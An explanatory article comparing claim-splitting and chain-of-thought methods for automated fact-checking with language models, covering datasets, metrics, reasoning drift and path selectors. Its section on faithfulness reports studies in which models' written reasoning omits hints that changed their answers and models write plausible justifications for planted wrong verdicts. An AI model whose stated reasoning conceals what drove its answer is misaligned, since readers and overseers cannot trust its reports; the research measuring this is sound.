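# Automated fact-checking by splitting claims or by chain-of-thought reasoning: how the two approaches work, compare and fail

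## What an automated fact-checker does, and two ways to organise the work

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a statement is true. Journalists at organisations such as PolitiFact, a US website that rates statements by politicians and other public figures, do this by hand. They choose a statement, look for records and experts, and publish an article that ends in a rating. The work is slow, and a false statement has often spread widely before the article appears, so researchers have tried to automate parts of the process. In recent years they have mostly used large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in response to a written instruction, or prompt.

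Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, divide the job into three stages. A system picks out claims worth checking, searches for evidence, and then verifies each claim against that evidence. The verification stage takes a claim and evidence and returns a verdict, usually with a justification. Sahitaj's team had Meta's Llama 3 models return a step-by-step analysis, a verdict from a fixed list and a short explanation for the reader. The justification matters because, as Chen, Sriram and colleagues (2022) point out in *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims*, a verdict of "half-true" is not much use to someone who cannot tell which part of the claim is true.

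Language models can verify a claim in two ways. In the first, which researchers call decompose-then-verify, a system splits the claim into parts, checks each part against evidence and combines the results. In the second, one model reasons through the whole claim in a single written chain of thought and then gives its verdict. How well either works depends a good deal on what the claims look like, which verdicts the system can choose from and who supplies the evidence.

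### Where the claims come from

Researchers test these systems on claims that people have already given a verdict. Three commonly used datasets contain claims made in public. ClaimDecomp, built by Chen's team, is the most purely political. It consists of PolitiFact claims, each with yes/no sub-questions that annotators derived from the fact-checker's reasoning. *QuanTemp* (V, Anand and colleagues, 2024) collects claims that contain a quantity or a date. About a quarter come from PolitiFact, so many of them are political. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) takes claims from 50 fact-checking organisations and gives each one questions answered from web pages.

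Three more datasets start from Wikipedia. Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020), in *HoVer*, had crowd-workers write claims that need two, three or four articles, or "hops", to check. One two-hop claim is about the racing driver Patrick Carpentier and his Ford Fusion. The three-hop version replaces his name with "The Rookie of The Year in the 1997 CART season", so a checker must first find out who that was. Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *FEVEROUS*, showed annotators a few sentences or a table from a Wikipedia page and asked them to write true and false claims from it. Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *WiCE*, took existing sentences from Wikipedia and checked them against the web pages they cite.

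*FELM* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which belongs to neither group, is a set of ChatGPT answers to questions in five domains, from world knowledge to mathematics. The answers are split into segments, and experts marked the segments that contain errors.

| Dataset | Size | Origin of the claims | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimDecomp | 1,200 claims | PolitiFact | PolitiFact's ratings |
| QuanTemp | 15,514 claims | 45 fact-checking organisations | true, false, conflicting |
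| AVeriTeC | 4,568 claims | 50 fact-checking organisations | supported, refuted, not enough evidence, conflicting evidence or cherry-picking |
| HoVer | 26,171 claims | crowd-workers, from Wikipedia | supported, not supported |
| FEVEROUS | 87,026 claims | annotators, from Wikipedia text and tables | supported, refuted, not enough information |
| WiCE | 1,967 claims | existing Wikipedia sentences | supported, partially supported, not supported |
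| FELM | 4,425 segments of 847 answers | ChatGPT | correct, incorrect |

The origin of a claim affects what can be wrong with it. People or programs made many of the false claims in HoVer and FEVEROUS by negating true ones or swapping a name. A real political claim can mislead in ways that can't be traced to a single word. For example, ClaimDecomp includes a Facebook post about Nancy Pelosi buying Tesla shares the day before President Biden signed an order on electric vehicles for the government. The annotators' sub-questions for it include "Were the stock purchases improper insider trading?", although the post never mentions insider trading.

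### Verdicts

The simplest scheme has two verdicts, "supported" and "refuted". Evidence sometimes leaves a claim open, so many datasets add a third, "not enough evidence". People find it hard to tell "refuted" from "not enough evidence". Jiang's team give the example of a claim that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film by an American director, where the evidence describes a 2010 film by the English director Christopher Nolan. The directors' nationalities differ, but Bale could have made another film that year, so the evidence does not refute the claim. When a further annotator relabelled 100 claims from the HoVer dataset, only 63% of the labels matched the majority label. The team then merged "refuted" and "not enough evidence" into "not supported", and agreement rose to 90%.

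Aly and colleagues distinguished refuted claims from those with not enough evidence in a different way. Their annotators asked themselves whether the claim would mislead them, given the evidence. By this test, "Shakira is Canadian" is refuted by evidence that describes her as a Colombian singer and doesn't mention Canada. In FEVER, an older Wikipedia dataset that requires an explicit contradiction, the same pair would count as not enough evidence. A system can therefore give the same verdict on the same claim and evidence and be right on one dataset but wrong on the other.

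Published tests do not always use every verdict in a dataset. Zheng and Lee (2025), in *Reasoning-CV*, describe FEVEROUS as having no "not enough evidence" label and use only its supported and refuted claims. However, 4,242 FEVEROUS claims, about 5% of the total, have that label. A FEVEROUS score may therefore come from a choice between two verdicts, which is easier than the original choice among three.

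Real claims also need verdicts between true and false. AVeriTeC's fourth verdict covers conflicting evidence and claims that are technically true but leave out something important. QuanTemp uses "conflicting" for much the same purpose. PolitiFact has six ratings. "True" means accurate with nothing significant missing, and "Mostly True" means accurate but in need of clarification. "Half True" claims leave out important details or take things out of context, while "Mostly False" claims contain an element of truth but ignore critical facts. "False" means inaccurate, and "Pants on Fire" means inaccurate and ridiculous.

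Researchers often reduce this scale to fewer classes and have to choose how to group the ratings. Sahitaj and colleagues merged "Pants on Fire" into "False" to get five classes, then combined neighbouring ratings to get three. In their two-class version, they counted "Half True" as true. A system that called a half-true claim false would therefore be marked wrong, though many readers would agree with it.

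### Gold evidence and the open book

Zheng and Lee distinguish two evidence settings. In the gold-evidence setting, the dataset provides evidence known to settle the claim, so the test measures only the system's judgement. In the open-book setting, the system must find its own evidence, so a wrong verdict can come from a bad search or bad reasoning.

HoVer illustrates how much accuracy a checker can lose when it has to find its own evidence. Jiang's team trained a checker based on BERT, a small language model of that period. It classified 81.2% of claims correctly when given all the right evidence, and 73.7% when it had to search. With no evidence it still classified 63.7% correctly, although about half the claims are supported and guessing would therefore score about 50%. The wording of the claims must contain some clues to the right answer.

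Both the gold-evidence and open-book settings vary across datasets. In HoVer, the gold evidence is a few sentences from Wikipedia articles, which a system still has to connect. In their gold setting for QuanTemp, V and co-workers supply the paragraph in which a professional fact-checker justified the rating, which comes close to supplying the answer. In open-book tests on FEVEROUS, systems can use all of English Wikipedia. AVeriTeC comes with a fixed store of roughly 1,000 web articles per claim. *ClaimCheck* (2025) compares several systems on AVeriTeC, some of which use that store while others search the live web.

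### Why plain accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of claims on which a system gives the right verdict. It can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the others. In real fact-checks, "false" is the most common verdict because journalists mostly pick claims that look false. QuanTemp's test set has 2,495 claims: 474 true, 1,423 false and 598 conflicting. A program that always answers "false" would be 57% accurate on this set.

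Balanced accuracy is one of two other scores that can be used to detect a program that always answers "false". It is the share of correct answers within each verdict class, averaged across the classes. The always-false program gets 0% of the true claims right, 100% of the false ones and 0% of the conflicting ones, so it scores 33.3%, the same as random guessing among three options.

Macro-F1 also penalises wrong guesses. For each verdict, precision P is the share of the system's answers with that verdict that are right, and recall R is the share of claims deserving that verdict that receive it. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are. For "false", the program has P = 0.570 and R = 1, so its F1 is 0.726, and for the other two verdicts its F1 is 0. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three, 0.242, or 24.2 on the 100-point scale that most papers use.

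Compare a second, imaginary program that gets exactly half of each class right and spreads its mistakes evenly over the two wrong verdicts.

| Program | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "false" | 57.0 | 33.3 | 24.2 |
| Right on half of each class | 50.0 | 50.0 | 47.3 |

When most claims in a dataset have the same verdict, a program that always gives that verdict can score higher on accuracy than one that tries to check the claims. In *ClaimCheck*'s comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4o, working without any evidence, reached 53.2% accuracy on AVeriTeC's development set. Always answering "refuted" would have scored 61.0%, the share of those claims that fact-checkers had refuted. FELM is more lopsided, with about 82% of its segments correct, so a checker that never finds an error has an accuracy of about 82% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

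### Splitting the claim, or reasoning through it whole

In decompose-then-verify, a model called the decomposer splits a claim into sub-claims, each meant to make sense alone, or into sub-questions. The system looks for evidence on every part, and a verifier, often the same model under another prompt, judges the parts one at a time. An aggregation rule then combines the judgements into one verdict. A common rule is a logical "and", under which the claim is true only if every part is true. Zheng and Lee write this as V = v₁ ∧ v₂ ∧ … ∧ vₚ, where each v is the judgement on one of p sub-claims. The approach took shape in 2022 and 2023. The ClaimDecomp team trained a model to write sub-questions for political claims, and Kamoi and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to split Wikipedia sentences into statements, three per sentence on average. For long texts, Min and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split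 the text into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and measured the share that a trusted source supports, which was 58% for ChatGPT.

Chain-of-thought verification checks the whole claim in a single model call. The model receives the claim and all the evidence, with an instruction to think step by step, and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. There is no separate decomposer or aggregation rule, so any splitting and weighing happens in the written reasoning. Zheng and Lee observed that GPT-4o, prompted this way, goes through a claim's key facts one by one without being told to. The method comes from chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2022. They put worked examples in the prompt, with the intermediate steps written out, and found that large models imitated the steps and solved more reasoning problems. Later "reasoning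 models", such as OpenAI's o1-preview, produce long chains without such examples.

The two approaches differ in how much computation they need and in what information is available for each judgement. For a claim with four parts, decompose-then-verify needs one call to split the claim and four to judge the parts, plus a search for each part, whereas a chain needs one call. Decomposition gives every part its own search and its own verdict, which a reader can inspect, but the verifier normally judges each part without access to the others. A chain's input contains the whole claim and all the evidence, including any that is irrelevant.

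### One claim, handled both ways

A claim from QuanTemp illustrates the difference: "The 1956 Republican Party platform supported equal pay, the minimum wage ..." In October 2014 readers sent PolitiFact a meme by the group Occupy Democrats that listed seven policies from the platform, and Issa and Jacobson (2014) summarised it in those words in *Viral meme says 1956 Republican platform was pretty liberal*. "And more" stands for the other three policies: federal help for low-income communities, Social Security and wider unemployment benefits. Issa and Jacobson rated the claim Mostly True, and the correct verdict on QuanTemp's coarser scale is true.

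A decomposer would be expected to find four sub-claims. The Republican Party Platform of 1956 has a passage on each.

| Sub-claim | What the platform contains |
|---|---|
| The 1956 Republican Party platform supported equal pay. | A promise to "assure equal pay for equal work regardless of Sex" |
| The 1956 Republican Party platform supported the minimum wage. | A promise to extend the federal minimum wage to "as many more workers as is possible and practicable" |
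| The 1956 Republican Party platform supported asylum for refugees. | Praise for the Refugee Relief Act, which gave asylum to thousands, and support for extending it |
| The 1956 Republican Party platform supported protections for unions. | A statement that protecting workers' right to organise and bargain collectively is "firm and permanent policy" |

Each sub-claim repeats the party and the year, because "supported the minimum wage" would be useless as a search query on its own. As a sub-question, the first would read "Did the 1956 Republican Party platform support equal pay?" All four sub-claims are judged true, so the "and" rule labels the whole claim true. The sub-claims leave out "and more" because it contains nothing definite to check.

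For the other method, Chungkham, V and colleagues (2025), in *Think Right, Not More*, use a prompt that tells the model to study the details of claim and evidence, reason through the evidence step by step and choose between true, false and conflicting. With the platform as evidence, a sound chain might run like this:

> The claim lists four policies and ties them to 1956. The platform promises equal pay for equal work. It calls for the minimum wage to cover more workers, which counts as support. It praises a law that gave refugees asylum and backs extending it. It defends the right to organise unions, and its promise to protect management too does not cancel that. "And more" is vague, though the platform also mentions Social Security and unemployment insurance. All four policies appear in the 1956 document, so the verdict is true.

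In an open-book test, both methods start from search results rather than the platform itself. Chungkham's team print two of the snippets their search returned for this claim. One summarises the 1956 promises, and the other quotes the party's 1928 platform, which also favoured a minimum wage. A checker has to use the date to exclude the older text.

In PolitiFact's rating, Issa and Jacobson stopped short of "True" partly because the meme left out other parts of the same platform that counted as conservative in 1956. None of the four sub-claims covers that omission. A chain of thought can include it, but the model must then decide how much it should count.

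## Checking the whole claim in one chain of thought

A chain-of-thought prompt can give more detailed instructions than "think step by step." Zheng and Lee tell the model to verify "each crucial component" of the claim in order of appearance, in no more than ten numbered steps, and to make every step as small as the logic allows. The model ends with "support" or "refute" in curly braces so that a program can extract the verdict.

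One of Zheng and Lee's examples is a one-sentence claim about the American fantasy writer Joseph Nassise. It contains six facts: he is a bestselling author, he lives in Arizona, he wrote each of three named series, and he was president of the Horror Writers Association from 2002 to 2005. GPT-4o gave each fact its own step and matched it to a line of the evidence. In a seventh step it looked for discrepancies, found none and concluded "support". GPT-4o had no list of the facts to work from, but a decomposer would have produced much the same six. Zheng and Lee see chains like this as a reason to drop the separate splitting stage. The example is somewhat favorable to their case, because their prompt asks for a check of each component and, in this case, also told GPT-4o the correct verdict.

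The text the model writes becomes part of its input, and the model produces a verdict from the whole input at once. Because no fixed rule combines the steps, the model may reject a claim over one wrong detail in one chain and treat the same detail as minor in the next.

Many claims need little reasoning to check. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, had GPT-4o-mini write reasoning chains for nine datasets and kept the roughly 24,000 that ended in the right verdict. In most of these chains, the model found a passage that matched the claim and stopped there. Chains that combined several pieces of evidence were much rarer overall, although they made up about half of the chains for one dataset. A high score on such benchmarks therefore measures the ability to find and match text more than the ability to reason.

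The order of the output also matters, because a language model writes from left to right and only the text before the verdict can influence it. Zheng and Lee put the verdict last. In their study of numerical claims, Chungkham and colleagues tell the model to reason step by step, but the answer format in their prompt puts the label before the justification. A model that follows this format literally outputs its verdict before any reasoning, so the reasoning can only explain the verdict after the fact.

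### Worked examples, votes and path selectors

The simplest addition to the basic prompt is a few worked examples, making it a "few-shot" prompt. Chungkham's team include two. In one, the claim is that Argentina's central bank was considering putting the footballer Lionel Messi on its 1,000-peso note. The evidence repeats reports that the bank was considering it. The verdict is "false", and the justification refers to the bank's website, which the evidence doesn't mention. The example comes from a real fact-check, but it shows the model a verdict that depends on a fact outside the evidence.

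Another option is self-consistency, in which the system runs the same prompt several times and takes the most common verdict. Language models choose each next word partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different chains. This method works if the mistakes vary from chain to chain, but not if most chains make the same one.

Best-of-N sampling also produces several chains, but a trained path selector scores them and the system adopts the verdict of the highest-scoring chain, even if all the others disagree. Chungkham and colleagues made their selector from Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. They sampled several chains for each claim in QuanTemp's training set and gave each chain a label y, which was 1 if its verdict matched the fact-checkers' and 0 if it didn't. The selector reads the claim, the chain and its verdict and outputs a score s between 0 and 1. Training minimises

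−[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)],

which is small when chains with the right verdict score near 1 and the others near 0. The team describe this as scoring the reasoning process. However, the labels depend only on the final verdict, so a chain that gets there by a bad argument still counts as a good example.

Sampling ten chains takes about ten times as much computation as sampling one, so the team also built an adaptive version that samples ten only when a claim looks hard. They counted a training claim as easy if the model judged it correctly without sub-questions, and as hard if the model needed sub-questions or got it wrong even with them. They then took the model's internal numerical representation of every claim at each layer and reduced each group to one typical direction per layer. The method assigns a new claim to the group that its representation resembles in most layers. Easy claims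 get one chain, which cut the running time by a factor of 1.8. The sorting is only fairly accurate, with a weighted precision of 71% against human judgements of 100 claims.

Developers train reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, to write long chains of thought. The models often go back over earlier steps, which can catch a mistake or introduce one.

### Reasoning drift

Chungkham and colleagues use the term "reasoning drift" for cases where a model starts reasoning correctly but then abandons that line of reasoning because it misreads varied evidence or fails to combine it. They distinguish this from overthinking, where a model writes far more than a simple question needs. Drift can happen even in a chain of a few sentences.

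Their two main examples show that small details can lead the model to a wrong verdict. For the claim about the 1956 Republican platform, the evidence included the stray quotation from 1928 as well as the summary of the 1956 promises. The model wrote that the evidence supported much of the claim, but it answered "conflicting" because some quotes came from earlier years and the 1956 platform didn't explicitly state every point. The second reason is wrong, since the 1956 snippet covers all four policies. Nine of the ten sampled chains ended in "conflicting", so the majority vote was wrong too. The path selector chose the tenth, which ended in "true".

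The other claim is that money sent home by Kenyans abroad reached "an all-time high of over KSh400 billion in 2021". One snippet gave the same figure in Kenyan shillings, and another gave a record 3,718 million US dollars. The two amounts match at about 108 shillings to the dollar, close to the exchange rate at the time. The model wrote that the evidence conflicted about the exact amount and that some figures were not directly comparable, and it answered "conflicting". Here too the path selector picked a chain that ended in "true". That verdict is right, but the chain didn't do the currency conversion that would justify it either. It attributed the difference to "minor variations in the wording and units".

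Small models can convert units. Rao and Callison-Burch show a chain of thought from a one-billion-parameter verifier checking "Water boils at 100C" against a document that gives 212F. The verifier converted the units and accepted the claim, while a larger verifier that writes no reasoning rejected it. But the chain also includes the false statement that 100C equals 100F, two sentences before the correct figure.

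To estimate how common drift is, Chungkham's team sampled 100 QuanTemp claims. GPT-4o-mini judged the chains for drift, and two graduate volunteers checked its judgements. The volunteers agreed with each other fairly well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). GPT-4o-mini's judgements were right only 69% of the time. After the volunteers' corrections, about 34% of the claims showed drift.

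That figure is rough. The judge could see the correct verdict, which may have led it to label any wrong chain as drift. The instructions printed in the paper also ask the judge a different question, whether the path selector's chain had corrected the drift in the ordinary one. They count being too strict about numbers as drift, though a chain can do that without abandoning a correct line of reasoning.

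The main experiment measured how much the extra chains help, using macro-F1 with up to ten chains per claim, on QuanTemp's test set and 200 claims from ClaimDecomp. The path selector was trained only on QuanTemp. For every claim, a keyword search and then a ranking model picked three snippets from a collection, so some of the errors come from poor evidence.

| Method | QuanTemp, Llama 3.1 8B | QuanTemp, GPT-4o-mini | ClaimDecomp, Llama 3.1 8B | ClaimDecomp, GPT-4o-mini |
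|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 44.8 | 47.3 | 36.1 | 43.4 |
| Majority vote | 46.2 | 45.1 | 34.8 | 43.9 |
| Best-of-N with path selector | 53.2 | 49.2 | 39.1 | 48.1 |
| Adaptive best-of-N | 53.9 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.2 |
| Best chain always picked | 72.9 | 66.0 | 76.4 | 62.2 |

A single chain scores well above the 24.2 that always answering "false" would get on QuanTemp, but its score is still not good. Majority voting barely changes the scores and sometimes lowers them. The path selector helps in all four columns, though much more for Llama on QuanTemp (8.4 points over one chain) than for GPT-4o-mini (1.9 points). With GPT-4o-mini, plain best-of-N raised F1 on false claims from 63.1 to 74.8 but lowered it on true claims from 40.7 to 26.3, which the average does not show. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length by default, scored 42.3 on QuanTemp, slightly below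 one ordinary Llama chain.

These scores are safer to quote than the paper's headline figure, an 18.8% improvement over a single chain for the adaptive method. That figure is a relative gain, and it matches the increase from 44.8 to 53.2 with plain best-of-N. The adaptive method's score of 53.9 is a relative gain of 20.3%.

The last row shows a perfect path selector, which finds a correct chain whenever one of the ten has the right verdict. It exaggerates what a real selector could do, because there are only three verdicts and ten random guesses would include the right one for 98% of claims. The more useful fact is that even this selector scores far below 100, because all ten chains were wrong for many claims. Using more chains did help, up to the ten at which the team stopped because of cost. With Llama on QuanTemp, the adaptive method scored 50.6 with three chains, 51.5 with five and 53.9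 with ten.

### Adding sub-questions to the chains

Chungkham's team then tested whether splitting the claim would improve results further. They generated yes/no sub-questions in the style of ClaimDecomp and repeated the QuanTemp experiment with Llama. With majority voting, macro-F1 barely changed (46.2 without sub-questions, 46.4 with them). With best-of-N, it fell from 53.2 to 51.8, and almost all of the loss was on claims whose correct verdict is "conflicting", where F1 dropped from 40.3 to 35.2.

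The team attributes the result to sub-questions about side issues, which set off the drift that the path selector was supposed to prevent. They also argue that ten different chains already cover the different aspects of a claim, which makes splitting redundant. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment was narrow. It used one small model, the difference was 1.5 points, and the sub-questions were added to sampled chains. It therefore provides little evidence about a pipeline that judges every part separately and combines the judgements by a rule.

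A similar result comes from CheckThat!, an annual fact-checking competition. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) describes a task that applies this idea of spending more computation on reasoning to claims with quantities or dates. The organisers supplied the reasoning chains, and entrants had to rank them and derive a verdict. Sinha and Shrestha (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, trained a path selector for this and reached a macro-F1 of 59.0 on the English claims. When they also split each claim into at most two sub-claims, the score fell to 55.8.

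Their method puts splitting at a disadvantage, however, because each sub-claim kept the verdict of the whole claim in training. If a claim is false because of its second half, the true first half is also labelled "false", and the selector learns from a wrong example. Their scores also varied widely by verdict, with an F1 of 88.8 on false claims, 72.4 on true ones and only 12.7 on conflicting ones, which Chungkham's models also handled poorly.

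### Contradictions, thresholds and memory

A chain of thought can contradict itself. Zheng and Lee give an example from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model partway through their Reasoning-CV fine-tuning. The claim describes a suburb of Louisville, Kentucky, as the headquarters of the company founded by John Schnatter, which is the pizza chain Papa John's. In step 2 the model correctly wrote that Jeffersontown is a suburb of Louisville. In step 5 it wrote that the claim wrongly identifies Louisville as the suburb, and it answered "refute", although the chain already contained everything needed for the right verdict.

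A different problem is deciding how closely the evidence has to match the claim. Another claim is that "many" of the works of the Australian writer Dallas John Baker are gay-themed. The evidence has "some", the dataset's verdict is "support", and the model answered "refute". The model's answer is arguably fair, because "some" does not imply "many". But the annotators accepted the paraphrase, and a checker that applies a stricter standard than theirs will score lower.

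Verifiers were too strict in other tests too. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of claims from peer reviews of scientific papers, includes a manual analysis of 150 errors made by five verifiers. In 83 of them (55.3%), the verifier had the right passage but failed to label the claim as supported because a detail, such as an exact count, did not appear word for word. In another 36%, the search had missed the passage.

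Rao and Callison-Burch found the same excess caution in their one-billion-parameter verifier, where it accounted for 41.4% of errors on scientific claims. On general claims, the verifier more often made the opposite mistake, accepting a claim because it shared words with the document. A stricter prompt would therefore help on scientific claims but hurt on general ones.

Longer chains may not fix these problems. In a test of a one-billion-parameter verifier, *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports the best accuracy for medium-length chains. The shortest chains tended to accept claims on a superficial match, and the longest tended to reject correct claims. Harder claims also lead to longer chains, so length itself may not cause the errors. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) studies general problems rather than fact-checking. Of 312 long chains from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, 71% contained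 phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider", and those chains had 12% lower accuracy than the rest. Here too, difficulty may explain the result, since the model may well reconsider its answer mostly when the problem is hard.

A language model can also use information it learned in training, whether or not it is given evidence. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) asked Llama 3.1 to check claims without evidence. It answered "not enough evidence" for nearly half of them and gave a verdict on the others. Using information from training can be harmless for well-known facts, but it defeats the purpose of looking up evidence when a claim concerns recent events or when that information is wrong.

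Longer reasoning may make this worse. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) examines questions a model has to answer from memory. In one chain, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b started out unsure, became more confident and ended with a wrong answer. With longer reasoning, wrong answers appeared earlier in the chains and were repeated more often, frequently with invented details.

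Supplying evidence doesn't reliably stop a model from using its memory. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. They asked a verifier for a verdict and the sentences it relied on, removed those sentences and asked again, for several rounds. A verifier that depends on the evidence should switch to "not enough evidence" once the deciding sentences are gone, but Llama models often kept their verdict. For the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, the model still answered "support" after the team removed the deciding sentence, and cited an unrelated one instead.

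Some of this persistence is legitimate, because a document can contain several sentences that support the same claim, and the first deletion may not remove them all. Persistence after several rounds of deletion is harder to justify. Deng's team reduced the problem by training on each claim twice, once with the full evidence and once without the deciding sentences, when the correct answer is "not enough evidence". This made the verdicts depend more on the evidence without reducing accuracy.

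### Does the written chain show how the model reached its verdict?

The case of the band Queen matters for justifications as well as verdicts, because the sentence the model cited was not the reason for its answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer, so a chain can be fluent and even correct without being faithful.

One reason for doubt is that models can write a chain of thought for a verdict that someone else has picked. Zheng and Lee use this ability to make training data, asking their model for one chain per possible verdict. One of their claims contains the false statement that the Can de Palleiro, a Spanish dog breed, comes from "Wong". When asked to argue for "refute", the model wrote that the breed comes from Galicia and concluded that the claim is wrong. When asked to argue for "support", it also wrote in its first step that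 the breed comes from Galicia, but four steps later it concluded that the evidence supports the claim.

The best-known test of whether sub-questions work better than an ordinary chain of thought comes from *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore, to a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. They compared an ordinary chain with two forms of splitting. In one, the model wrote sub-questions ("When was the band The Shins formed?") and answered them in a single text. In the other, it answered each sub-question in a separate call that did not include the original question, and a final call then used the answers. The separate calls resemble decompose-then-verify,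 except that a model rather than a rule combines the answers.

To test faithfulness, the team planted a mistake in one step and had the model continue from there. If the final answer never changes, the written reasoning probably has little effect on it. They also ran the questions with a user remark that suggested a wrong answer. None of the chains they examined mentioned the remark, so any loss of accuracy came from an influence the written reasoning left out.

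| Measure (%) | Ordinary chain | Sub-questions in one text | Sub-questions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Separate calls gave the most faithful reasoning and the lowest accuracy. They protect against the user's suggestion because the model never sees it while answering a sub-question. Sub-questions answered in one text don't have this protection, and they did worse than an ordinary chain. The planted-mistake test can make a model look unfaithful when it has noticed the mistake, corrected it and kept its answer. The study also covers only one model, which is now very old, and its questions are not fact-checks.

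Tests of reasoning models have used a similar method. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026) repeated the test in *Lie to Me* with 12 open-weight models. The share of chains that acknowledged the hint's influence ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across models, the share was lowest (35.5%) when the hint was that the model had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation, and it was 53.9% when the hint was an expert's supposed opinion.

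These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, compared with 39% in the earlier one, and 94.8% when Young classified the chains differently. Young's hints were also more explicit than those in the earlier test, which probably made models more likely to mention them.

The most important finding for fact-checking is that reasoning models mentioned the hint far more often in their thinking texts than in their final answers. By a keyword count, it appeared in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its thinking texts and in none of its answers. A fact-checking service that shows readers only the final answer would often hide such an influence from them.

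### Eight ways to ask for a justification

*Explainable Fact-Checking with Large Language Models* (Serafeimidi, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, reports a similar test on fact-checks. It compares eight prompt styles on 350 PolitiFact claims from QuanTemp and 150 claims from HoVer, using Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini. The evidence for the PolitiFact claims was the fact-checkers' own text with the verdict removed, so the models did not have to search. One style was a chain-of-thought prompt, and another followed FOLK, a method by Haoran Wang and Kai Shu that turns a claim into logical statements and asks a question about each.

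The splitting prompt had the lowest accuracy on QuanTemp for both models, at 54.9% for GPT-4o-mini and 49.7% for Llama. GPT-4o-mini scored above 63% with the chain-of-thought prompt. On HoVer, Llama scored 43.3% with the splitting prompt, below the 50% expected from guessing. Llama often failed to follow complicated instructions, so this result may be due more to the model's size than to splitting. A few-shot prompt had the highest accuracy on HoVer for both models, at 65.3% and 63.3%.

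Serafeimidi also had a language model rate from 1 to 5 how well each justification fitted the evidence. All the styles scored between about 3.9 and 4.5 on QuanTemp. She then added a sentence to the prompt stating that the claim "is considered False", whatever the truth. With six of the eight styles, GPT-4o-mini gave this wrong label on 47 to 73% of claims, and Llama on 38 to 68%, though some of those would have been mistakes anyway. The ratings hardly changed, with justifications for the supplied verdict still scoring about 4.3 to 4.5. Such ratings measure whether an explanation seems to fit the evidence, and the models could write one that did even for a verdict they had been given.

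The FOLK prompt was the most resistant to planted labels overall. When the planted label was "conflicting", it followed the label on at most 7% of claims. The prompts printed in the thesis suggest why. FOLK takes two calls, and the second, which produces the verdict, contains the claim and the answered questions but not the planted label. Most of the other styles had the label in the same call as the verdict. Radhakrishnan's separate calls protected against a user's suggestion in the same way. The protection comes from what the prompt contains, not from the use of sub-questions.

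### What a reader can check

If a system lists each sub-question with its answer and a passage, a reader can check one item without following the rest of the argument. If a fixed "and" rule combines the answers, the reader can also recompute the verdict. A step in an ordinary chain of thought may be just as clear, but nobody can tell from the text whether the verdict depended on it.

A reader can't tell from the list why the decomposer produced those questions and no others, or what it left out, such as the conservative parts of the 1956 platform. The reader also can't tell whether an answer came from the passage or from the model's memory. The deletion test that Deng and colleagues ran on whole claims would be just as necessary for each sub-question.

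If a model writes the final verdict from its answers to sub-questions, that last step is no easier to inspect than a chain of thought. Radhakrishnan and colleagues saw cases where the sub-answers supported more than one option, and the model chose one, sometimes correctly, without explaining why it rejected the others.

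## Splitting the claim into parts

The main reason for splitting a claim is that a verifier can overlook one false detail in a claim that is mostly true. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a claim that makes three assertions. If the evidence strongly supports two of them, that support can outweigh the evidence against the third and lead the verifier to accept the whole claim. Judging each assertion separately exposes the false one. Splitting helps only if the parts together mean the same as the claim, and researchers have given decomposers quite different instructions for writing those parts.

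### What a decomposer produces

The FActScore instruction is the simplest. It reads "Please breakdown the following sentence into independent facts" and comes with some worked examples. Min and colleagues chose the single fact as their unit because 40% of the ChatGPT sentences they examined mixed supported and unsupported information, so no single label fitted the sentence. An average sentence contained 4.4 facts, and a ChatGPT biography of about eight sentences contained about 35. Every fact has the same weight in the final score, whether it is the person's profession or a minor film credit.

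This suits biographies, where nearly every sentence can be checked. Chatbots also write advice, opinions and comparisons such as "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape", so *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims. Each claim describes a single event or state and keeps its details of time and place, so "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." stays whole. The model is given each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, which lets it replace pronouns with names. It extracted about two claims per sentence from biographies and 0.03 per sentence from short stories.

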